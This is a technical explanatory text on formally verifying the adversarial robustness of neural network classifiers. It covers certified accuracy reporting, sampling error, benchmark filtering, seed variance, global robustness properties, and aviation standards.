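The gap between the two bounds can depend more on the verifier than on the network. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, ran eight complete verifiers with their default settings on 79 image classifiers, using 100 images for each and a radius of 0.012. These are the results for the CIFAR-10 networks with ReLU units, where a query counts as solved if at least one verifier in the group solved it:

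| Verifiers | Proved | Violated | Unsolved | Share of claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five that use ordinary processors | 26 | 946 | 1,528 | between 1% and 62% |
| Three that use graphics processors | 102 | 2,262 | 136 | between 4% and 10% |

Both rows concern the same 2,500 queries. The first group's results leave almost everything open, while the second group's show that these networks are rarely robust at this radius. (Where verifiers disagreed, König appears to have counted the query as proved, so a few of the proofs may be wrong.)

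An incomplete verifier can rank two networks in the wrong order. This has happened with certified training, which trains a network so that a verifier can easily find good lower bounds on its margins. Many such methods calculate the bounds with interval arithmetic, which is called interval bound propagation (IBP). Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, retrained CIFAR-10 networks with published settings and checked them at radius 2/255 with the incomplete verifier CROWN. CROWN gave a certified accuracy of 53.2% for plain IBP and 46.3% for SABR, a newer method. But no sound verifier could certify more than 57.5% for the IBP network, because that was its accuracy under attack. Complete verification had certified 62.8% for the original SABR network. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen recommend complete verification for comparing networks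 because incomplete results can mislead in this way.

### Sampling error and future inputs

A score from a random sample differs by chance from the score that the network would get on all inputs of the same kind. For a share p measured on n inputs, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

```
1.96 · √( p·(1 − p) / n )
```

A certified accuracy of 60% on 200 inputs therefore has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way. The margin of error is about 3 points on 1,000 inputs and about 1 point on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. Halving it takes four times as many inputs. In the example with 1,000 inputs, the sampling error adds to the gap left by the unknown answers, so the true robust accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 68%.

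If a verifier proves the claim for all 200 inputs in a sample, the score is 100%, but up to about 1.5% of other inputs could still fail, at 95% confidence.

Two networks are easier to compare when they are tested on the same inputs. Suppose a verifier proves 130 of 200 inputs for network A and 120 for network B, a difference of 5 points. With a separate sample for each network, the margin of error on the difference would be 9.5 points. If the inputs are the same and 110 of them are proved for both networks, the margin shrinks to 5.3 points, which is still slightly too large to tell which network is better.

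These calculations assume that the test inputs are independent and that future inputs will come from the same source. An engineer learns much less from 200 consecutive frames of one drive than from 200 unrelated photographs, and learns little about driving at night from either set if all the pictures show daylight. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen point out that designers want to know about every relevant ball, but that nobody has formally described which balls are relevant. People use a test set to estimate robustness, with no guarantee for unseen inputs.

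The proofs rarely cover a new input. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen measured the distance from each MNIST test image to its nearest neighbour, and even the closest pair was 0.33 apart. At the usual radius of 0.1, no ball around a test image contains another test image, so a new digit will probably lie outside all of the balls. The score is therefore a statistical estimate, even though it is computed from proofs.

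### Filtered benchmarks

Sampling formulas do not apply when someone has removed inputs according to how hard they are to verify. Competition benchmarks often leave out queries that every verifier can solve, because these do not help to compare verifiers. According to König, the image benchmarks of the 2022 competition left out misclassified images.

Kaulen and colleagues describe stronger filtering in the 2025 competition. For the vision-transformer benchmark, the α,β-CROWN team attacked CIFAR-10 images at radius 1/255, with 100 steps from each of 1,000 starting points. They removed the images on which the attack succeeded and those that a simple CROWN-like method could prove robust, then randomly chose 100 of the rest for each of two networks. For their CIFAR-100 benchmark, they removed the images that basic CROWN could prove robust but kept some with known violations.

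In the example with 1,000 inputs, suppose a simple method can prove 400 of the 550 robust cases. Removing these and the 200 inputs that the attack breaks leaves 300 queries, of which the full verifier proves 150, or 50%. If a better simple method proves 500 of the robust cases, only 200 queries are left and the full verifier proves 50 of them, or 25%. The network and its certified accuracy of 55% have not changed. The share proved on a filtered benchmark is useful for comparing verifiers on the same queries, but it does not measure how robust the networks are.

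### Differences between training runs

Two networks trained in the same way can get very different scores. A number called the seed determines the random choices in training, such as the initial weights. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST and ten to detect frost in pictures of the surface of Mars. Within each group, only the seed differed. Training stopped when test accuracy reached 99.4% on MNIST or 84% on the Mars pictures. The researchers ran α,β-CROWN on 100 test inputs for each network, with a limit of five minutes per query.

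| Images | Radius | Mean share proved | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The gap between the best and worst MNIST networks reached 83 points, although the standard deviation of their test accuracy was 0.057 points. Le and Cao also looked at 11 papers on improving certified robustness. None gave confidence intervals, and each paper's largest improvement was between 2 and 10 points. They conclude that such improvements are probably unconvincing.

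Le and Cao's experiment doesn't support so broad a conclusion. They used ordinary training, whereas the 11 papers propose ways to increase certified robustness. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos trained networks with several certified methods, using three seeds each, and found a standard deviation of at most 0.5 points. Le and Cao also chose radii at which the score changes quickly. The mean on MNIST fell by 59 points between radii of 0.006 and 0.008, so a small difference in how far a network's robustness extends makes a large difference in its score. At the customary radius of 0.1, ordinary networks would probably all score close to zero, with little variation.

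The network that scores best on one set of inputs may not score best on another. To test this, Le and Cao split the 100 inputs into two halves and compared each network's scores on them. The correlation was at least 0.97 on MNIST, but between 0.31 and 0.83 on the Mars pictures, depending on the radius. The low values are weak evidence, because with only ten networks a correlation of 0.31 has a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 0.8. Choosing the network with the best score also biases that score upward. If ten networks all had a true rate of 60% and their results on 200 inputs varied independently, the best one would score about 65% on average. Testing the chosen network on fresh inputs removes this bias.

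Variation between seeds does not affect a proof about a particular network, but if a company retrains its classifier with a new seed, the old score no longer applies.

### How tuning changes a score

Certified training has settings that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, and papers usually report only one choice of settings. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos argue that this makes comparisons between methods unreliable. They gave each of four methods the same budget of three automated searches with 100 trials each, and scored each trial with fast incomplete verifiers. They then ran α,β-CROWN on a selection of the networks with the best trade-offs, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query.

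The new search found settings that improved on the published scores of some older methods. For CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CTBench, a 2025 comparison, had reported 67.6% clean and 57.1% certified accuracy, and the new settings gave 76.3% and 60.9%. At 8/255 the differences between methods were small, and the choice was mostly between higher clean accuracy and higher certified accuracy. One plain IBP network had 51.0% clean and 35.4% certified accuracy, while a SABR network had 56.1% and 34.3%. A user who rarely expects perturbations might reasonably prefer the SABR network, so a report should give both scores.

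They chose these settings based on test-set results. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos call this practice common but clearly problematic, because it favours settings that happen to suit the test images. When they repeated the search with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning, the trade-offs on the test set were always worse at 2/255 and almost always worse at 8/255. They conclude that published scores are substantially inflated. Part of the gap may instead arise because setting images aside can leave fewer for training.

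### The best scores on CIFAR-10

The highest certified accuracies from 2025 and 2026 in their comparison both come from the method MTL-IBP, which combines interval bounds with attacks during training. The last column gives results for networks that they retrained with the method's original settings, so it does not refer to exactly the same networks:

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy of the same network | Accuracy under attack of a similar network |
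|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 64.5% | 79.9% | 68.8% |
| 8/255 | 35.4% | 54.3% | 38.1% |

Certified accuracy is within about 4 points of accuracy under attack at 2/255 and 3 points at 8/255. For networks like these, better verifiers could therefore add only a few points to certified accuracy, and larger gains would have to come from better training. Even without perturbation, the network for 8/255 misclassifies almost half of the images.

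Neither score is necessarily the record. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports further improvements at 2/255. It also describes Lipschitz-based methods, which limit how fast a network's outputs can change as its input changes, as the undisputed leaders at 8/255. Progress at 8/255 has stalled among the IBP methods, since *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* had already reached 35.4% with MTL-IBP. Differences of a tenth of a point are not meaningful here, because the sampling error is about 1 point.

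### A score for a satellite fault detector

Longuet and colleagues report robustness rates for the two networks built to detect reaction-wheel faults. Each network has a single hidden layer of ten units, small enough for Marabou to settle every query, so the rates don't have to account for unknown answers.

The rates are shares of queries proved, and they count only signals that the system classifies correctly, so they are higher than certified accuracy would be. For one type of fault at the middle level of urgency, the system gives the right type and urgency in 79.7% of cases. If 90% of those were proved robust, certified accuracy for that class would be about 72%.

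The score also depends on which signals are tested. To represent the absence of one fault type, the researchers took 50 signals from each of six groups, only one of which consisted of healthy wheels. Each group therefore counts equally, but most signals in orbit should come from healthy wheels, so predicting false alarms would require weighting the groups by how often they occur.

A single average would also hide large differences between perturbations. The networks were sensitive to small changes in signal strength, but deleting up to half of the measurements had little effect for most classes.

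The proofs cover only the networks. Another program first turns the raw measurements into histograms, and the researchers knew of no tool that could verify this step, so they built the boxes from ten altered copies of each signal. Using 100 copies took roughly nine times as much computation and widened the boxes by only about 2%, so ten copies probably capture most of the range. Even so, the rates are not certified accuracies for the whole fault detector.

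### What a report must state

A certified accuracy of 55% means little on its own. The report should also give the details below, shown here with possible entries for the example with 1,000 inputs:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | the exact network file and the version of the preprocessing program |
| Inputs and their selection | 1,000 drawn at random from the test set, none removed |
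| Radius and units | 2/255 for each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1 before normalisation |
| Label rule | the true label, with ties counted as violations |
| Verifier | name, version and settings, and whether its proofs account for rounding |
| Time limit | 100 seconds per query, with the hardware |
| Results | 900 correct, of which 550 proved, 250 violated and 100 unknown |

The counts matter more than the percentage, because a reader can use them to calculate the other scores, the sampling error and the range for the true robust accuracy. The time limit helps a reader judge whether more computing might settle the unknown cases. Comparing training methods does not require a very long limit. When Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos cut the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds on CIFAR-10, their comparisons stayed the same, and the verification time for MTL-IBP at 2/255 fell from 1,311 to 208 hours.

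If the score is meant to describe a training method, the report should also give the number of training seeds, how much the score varies between them, and the data used for tuning.

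## What a proved claim guarantees and what it does not

A proof at radius ε guarantees that no input in the ball around x0 changes the class. This holds whether the input comes from random noise, a slightly faulty sensor, or an attacker who knows every weight in the network and has unlimited time. It also holds for attacks that nobody has invented yet, which testing cannot guarantee. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) points out that researchers have proposed many defences without proofs, and that later attacks designed around these defences often defeated them.

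### What follows from a proof

A proof for a set of inputs also holds for every subset of those inputs. It therefore covers every smaller radius and any other region inside the box, such as one where only some features may change.

The ball of radius ε around x0 also contains the ball of radius ε − r around any input x at distance r < ε from x0. In the running example, the proof at radius 0.1 around (0.9, 0.4) therefore also proves the claim at radius 0.04 around (0.84, 0.45), which is 0.06 away.

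The l2 ball of the same radius is covered too, because no single feature can change by more than the straight-line distance:

```
max_i |x_i − x0_i|  ≤  √( Σ (x_i − x0_i)² )  ≤  ε
```

This l2 guarantee is weak for images. At ε = 8/255, the l2 ball allows one colour value to change by 8 grey levels, or 64 values by one level each, while the box allows all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image to change by 8 levels. Anyone who needs protection over a useful l2 distance should prove robustness over that distance directly.

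### Other inputs

Local robustness guarantees do not extend to other samples in the data set, which the international standard *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (ISO/IEC, 2023) describes as a drawback. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) argue in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* that verifying more balls cannot cover all inputs in practice, because the input space usually has too many dimensions, each proof takes time, and proofs for some balls don't imply that the others are robust.

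The number of dimensions matters most. At ε = 8/255, a ball covers at most 16/255 of the range of each colour value, so its share of the space of 32 by 32 colour images is at most:

```
(16/255)^3072  ≈  10^−3694
```

Ten thousand such balls, one for each CIFAR-10 test image, would fill about 10^−3690 of the space. In the running example, which has only two features, 25 boxes with sides of 0.2 cover all the inputs. But the class stays the same throughout only 9 of these boxes, because the other 16 touch or contain a border between classes.

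Volume is nonetheless a poor measure of coverage. Almost all of the space consists of images that look like static, which no camera will produce. Cordeiro and colleagues note that the inputs a network receives in operation are usually a small part of the input space, and that there is no reason to require any particular behaviour elsewhere. The fraction of the space that a box fills also shrinks fast as features are added. A box in which every colour value runs from 0.05 to 0.95 contains a slightly faded copy of every possible image, yet it fills only about 10^−141 of the space.

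The share of new inputs that fall inside a proved ball is a better measure of coverage than volume. For images, this share is also close to zero, given the distances between MNIST digits described earlier. The objection about coverage is correct for this reason, not because the volume is tiny.

### Larger changes to a few features

At ε = 8/255, the ball includes images in which all 3,072 colour values have changed by 8 grey levels, but excludes an image in which a single value has changed by 9. A sticker on a road sign is therefore outside the ball, even if it covers only a few pixels.

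Most shifts and rotations are also outside the ball. When a picture moves sideways by one pixel, each pixel takes its neighbour's value, so the shifted picture lies in the ball only if no two neighbouring pixels differ by more than 8 levels. Any sharp edge puts it outside. ISO/IEC gives rotation by up to 5 degrees as an example of a local robustness property, but proving that property requires a different region, written with the methods described earlier for brightness and camera movement.

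The network may still be robust to changes that a proof does not cover. In the running example, the robustness radius is 0.15, but the second feature alone can rise by 0.23 before the class changes. A claim about changing one feature at a time would allow a larger change than the claim about changing both together.

### Correctness, confidence and the rest of the system

A robustness proof shows that the network gives the same class throughout the ball around x0. That class is correct throughout the ball only if the network is right at x0 and the true label stays the same in the ball. For example, a classifier that gives class 0 to every input is perfectly robust, but it is wrong on every input from another class.

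Some other properties do concern correct behaviour over a whole region. Cordeiro and colleagues cite one for the aircraft system ACAS Xu: if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". Engineers could state this property because the network's inputs are distances, angles and speeds instead of pixels.

A proof does not show that the network's confidence is calibrated either. A network is calibrated if its reported probabilities match how often it is right, so that it is right in 90% of the cases where it reports 90%. Calibration is measured over many cases, so a proof about a single ball cannot establish it. The confidence can also vary within a proved ball. In the running example at radius 0.1, the softmax probability of class 0 ranges from 38% to 52%.

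The surrounding system has to be checked separately. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a typical system as a network between two ordinary programs, one that turns objects in the world into numbers and one that turns the network's outputs into a decision. The proof covers only the network, and the first program can enlarge a small error. Suppose that x1 in the running example is the ratio of two readings, 0.18 and 0.20. If each reading can be wrong by 0.02, x1 can fall from 0.9 to 0.16/0.22, or about 0.73, well outside the ball of radius 0.1. Engineers can account for this by working out how far errors in the readings can move the features and choosing the region from that. Vehicle can also export a proved property to the proof checker Agda, where an engineer can use it as one step in a proof about the larger system.

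### Why the claim cannot hold everywhere

A network can be locally robust at every input only if it always predicts the same class.

To see why, take any two images u and v, with values between 0 and 1. No value differs by more than 1 between them. The straight line from u to v can be divided into 32 equal steps:

```
x(k) = u + (k/32)·(v − u)          k = 0, 1, ..., 32
```

Each step changes a value by at most 1/32, or 0.03125, which is less than 8/255, or about 0.03137. Every x(k) is a valid image because its values lie between those of u and v. If the network is robust at radius 8/255 around every image, x(0) and x(1) have the same class, as do x(1) and x(2), and so on up to x(32). Therefore u and v have the same class. Since u and v can be any two images, the network gives every image the same class.

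Restricting the claim to whole-number pixel values does not avoid this, because each value can move towards its target by up to 8 levels per step and reach it within 32 steps. A smaller radius only makes the walk longer, with at most 255 steps needed at a radius of 1/255.

In the running example, a walk from (0.9, 0.4) to (0.5, 0.5) takes four steps of at most 0.1:

| Input | x1 − x2 | Predicted class |
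|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0 |
| (0.8, 0.425) | 0.375 | 0 |
| (0.7, 0.45) | 0.25 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.475) | 0.125 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 1 |

The class changes on the third step, so the claim at radius 0.1 is false around (0.7, 0.45). Unless the network assigns every input the same class, some sequence of steps like this will cross a class boundary.

However, this argument still allows a network to be robust on every input that matters. Gradually changing a photograph of a cat into one of a lorry produces blends of the two that no camera would record. Leino and colleagues prove that if a network is robust at radius ε around two inputs and gives them different classes, the inputs must be more than 2ε apart. If real inputs with different labels are always that far apart, a network can in principle be robust and correct on all of them. The MNIST test images meet this condition at radius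 0.1, since no two of them are closer than 0.33.

### Three global properties

Global robustness is a guarantee over the whole input space. To make it achievable, researchers have weakened the requirement in several ways. In this table, x and x′ are any two valid inputs at most ε apart:

| Global property | Requirement on x and x′ | Running example at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust when confident | if class c leads at x by at least δ, the network also predicts c at x′ | true for class 0 with any δ above 0.267 |
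| Robust or abstaining | the classifier gives both the same class or abstains on at least one | true if it answers only where the class is robust at radius 0.05 |
| Bounded change | no logit differs by more than δ | true for δ = 0.4 |

All three properties compare the network's outputs on two inputs, so a counterexample is a pair of inputs. In *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, Boetius and Leue (2023) combine two copies of the original network with a small network that generates pairs of nearby inputs and another that checks the two outputs. A verifier that accepts such combined networks can then check the property without a special algorithm. It still has to search the whole input space instead of one small ball, which makes the problem much harder.

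### Robustness for confident inputs

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen require robustness only at inputs where the reference class scores at least δ higher than every other class. For a given class and perturbation, their verifier, VHAGaR, searches for the smallest δ that makes the classifier robust at all such inputs.

In the running example, this δ is about 0.267 for class 0 and a radius of 0.1. Class 0 leads by 0.3 at x0, so this result covers x0 without a separate proof. It also covers every other input where class 0 leads by more than δ, including inputs that nobody has collected.

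VHAGaR was tested on classifiers for MNIST, clothing images and CIFAR-10. When it could not find the exact δ within three hours, it returned a lower and an upper bound. The average gap between the bounds was 1.9, compared with 154.7 for Marabou, and VHAGaR was about 130 times faster. In one experiment, a 3-by-3-pixel black square covered the centre of a digit. VHAGaR found the exact lead above which the square could not turn a 2 into a 3. Sampling produced an estimate about three times too low, so anyone relying on it would have treated some inputs as robust when the square could change their classification.

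The gaps are measured in logits, whose scale is arbitrary, so a gap of 1.9 can be small for one network and large for another. A more serious problem is that VHAGaR considers every possible image, including pure noise. If a network is very confident about some noisy image near a decision boundary, δ has to be high, and few real photographs may reach that confidence. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen acknowledge that restricting the property to meaningful images would require a formal description of those images, which generally doesn't exist.

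### Classifiers that may abstain

Leino and colleagues add an extra output that means "not certified". The classifier gives its usual answer only when it can show that no change of size ε would alter the class. To do this quickly, they use a number K_i for each class, which limits how much logit i can change for each unit of change in the input. If class j has the highest logit, the extra output is:

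```
y_extra = max over i ≠ j of ( y_i + (K_i + K_j)·ε )
```

This assumes that class j falls and each rival rises as far as possible. If y_j is higher than y_extra, the predicted class cannot change within the radius. In the running example, K is 2 for class 1 and 4 for classes 0 and 2. At x0 with a radius of 0.1, the extra output is 1.0 + 6 × 0.1 = 1.6. This exceeds class 0's logit of 1.3, so the classifier abstains even though the robustness claim is true.

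A tighter bound limits the change in each margin instead of each logit. The margin over class 1 can change by at most 2 per unit of distance from x0, and the margin over class 2 by at most 4. Within radius 0.1, they can therefore fall by at most 0.2 and 0.4. The margins are 0.3 and 0.7 at x0, so both stay positive and the classifier returns class 0 for every input within that radius.

These limits apply over the whole input space, so they can be computed in advance, and checking each new input then takes almost no extra computation. Every answer comes with its own proof, which is the best available reply to the objection that proofs cover only test images. A system could do the same with an ordinary verifier, but Leino and colleagues note that even on small networks, most verifiers take several orders of magnitude longer than running the network.

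Abstaining also avoids the impossibility argument. If the classifier answers only where the class is robust at radius ε/2, two inputs that receive different classes must be more than ε apart. Any walk between them in steps of at most ε must therefore include at least one input where the classifier abstains.

The drawback is that the classifier sometimes gives no answer, and one that always abstained would satisfy the property trivially. The limits are also much too loose for most ordinary networks, so the network has to be trained for this purpose. On MNIST, Leino and colleagues obtained 63% certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 1.58, the best result at the time. On the other 37% of images, the classifier either abstained or gave a wrong answer. The method suits systems in which a person or a slower program can take over when the classifier abstains, but it is harder to use where the system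 must always act immediately.

### Bounding the change in the outputs

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks the bounded-change property from the table. Its verifier, SABRE, bounds how far each unit can differ between two copies of the network. If the bounds are too loose, SABRE splits the problem by whether one of these differences is positive or negative. On 817 test problems, including aircraft advisories, digits and traffic signs, it solved more problems than methods that split individual units, and solved them faster. SABRE is sound but incomplete, so any property it proves does hold, but it may fail to prove some properties that hold.

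This property suits controllers better than classifiers. Fukuda and colleagues use the example of adaptive cruise control, where similar traffic should lead to similar acceleration. For a classifier, the property has the same weakness as standard robustness, because a small change in the logits can still change the class. On the walk above, the step from (0.7, 0.45) to (0.6, 0.475) changes the class from 0 to 1, although no logit changes by more than 0.325. A bound on the change guarantees the class only where its lead exceeds 2δ. In the running example, 2δ is 0.8, far above the 0.267 that a direct analysis gives.

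### Standards and regulators

In ISO/IEC 24029-2, which covers formal methods, "stability" means the extent to which a network's output remains the same when its input changes. Local robustness of a classifier is one stability property. To prove that a network still performs well on noisy inputs, one must state a stability property, including the sets of inputs and outputs to which it applies. The property can set a fixed limit, much like choosing a radius, or involve finding the largest stable region, much like searching for the robustness radius.

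ISO/IEC recommends a stability criterion for any decision made by a neural network, such as a classification. Networks compared using this criterion must have the same task, input domain and objective. These sensible rules concern how people state and compare the property, so a developer could follow them while openly choosing a radius far too small to be useful. The standard also presents formal methods as complementing other methods. Statistical tests can demonstrate that a system keeps its performance under varying conditions, but proving it requires formal analysis.

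In April 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA), which concluded that formal methods can help meet several certification objectives, including those for stability and robustness. They tested this on a network that estimates how long mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment will last, which helps ground staff plan maintenance. This is a real industrial application, but the network predicts a number, not a class, and does not act during flight. ForMuLA recommends no specific tools, and EASA says existing tools need further development before they can handle larger networks.

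Cofer (2023), in slides about the Collins work, lists stability and robustness as separate properties to verify, whereas ISO/IEC treats stability as one kind of robustness property. Anyone who offers a local robustness proof as evidence therefore has to check how the requirement defines "stability" and "robustness".

EASA has since proposed more detailed rules in its notice NPA 2025-07, which contains draft specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and responds to the European Union's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the agency planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply these specifications to particular areas of aviation. EASA has also published a proposed third issue of its guidance for comment, which covers further techniques such as reinforcement learning. In a September 2026 paper for a conference of aviation authorities, the agency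 still presented both the notice and the third issue as proposals (EASA, 2026). Kirov notes in *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation* that the industry standard ED-324/ARP6983 is also unfinished. A company preparing evidence now therefore has no settled rules on which proofs aviation authorities will want.

### Is the property too narrow?

Boetius and Leue think the field concentrates too much on local properties. They argue that a network will very probably meet inputs unlike any known ones, and that proofs around known inputs give no guarantee for those inputs. Fukuda and colleagues also describe local robustness as limited in what it can express. But Kaulen and colleagues call formal guarantees essential for certification in safety-critical applications. EASA's position on ForMuLA makes the weaker claim that formal methods can be used for certain objectives.

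The University of York's assurance guidance, *Verification of the learned model*, calls for evidence that is comprehensive, covering all the requirements and operating conditions, and that relates to meaningful aspects of the system's context. Local robustness cannot be comprehensive on its own, so the critics are right to reject it as a complete safety case. Whether it relates to the context depends on the radius. A proof is relevant to an engineer if its radius is the measured error of the system's sensors, but a proof at a customary radius copied from a research paper may have little to do with the system.

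Local properties also have practical advantages over global ones. ISO/IEC notes that they are easier to specify. An engineer can check them on an existing network without adding an option to abstain, and a counterexample is a specific input, close to a known case, that a person can inspect. A single proof is only weak evidence in a network's favour, but even one confirmed counterexample is useful evidence against it.

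A proof can also rule out one possible cause of failure. In the running example, the instruments are accurate to within 0.05 and the claim is proved at 0.1. If the system later misclassifies an object whose true features are (0.9, 0.4), measurement error within 0.05 cannot be the cause on its own. The engineer can look for a fault elsewhere, such as in the preprocessing or in an instrument that no longer meets its specification.
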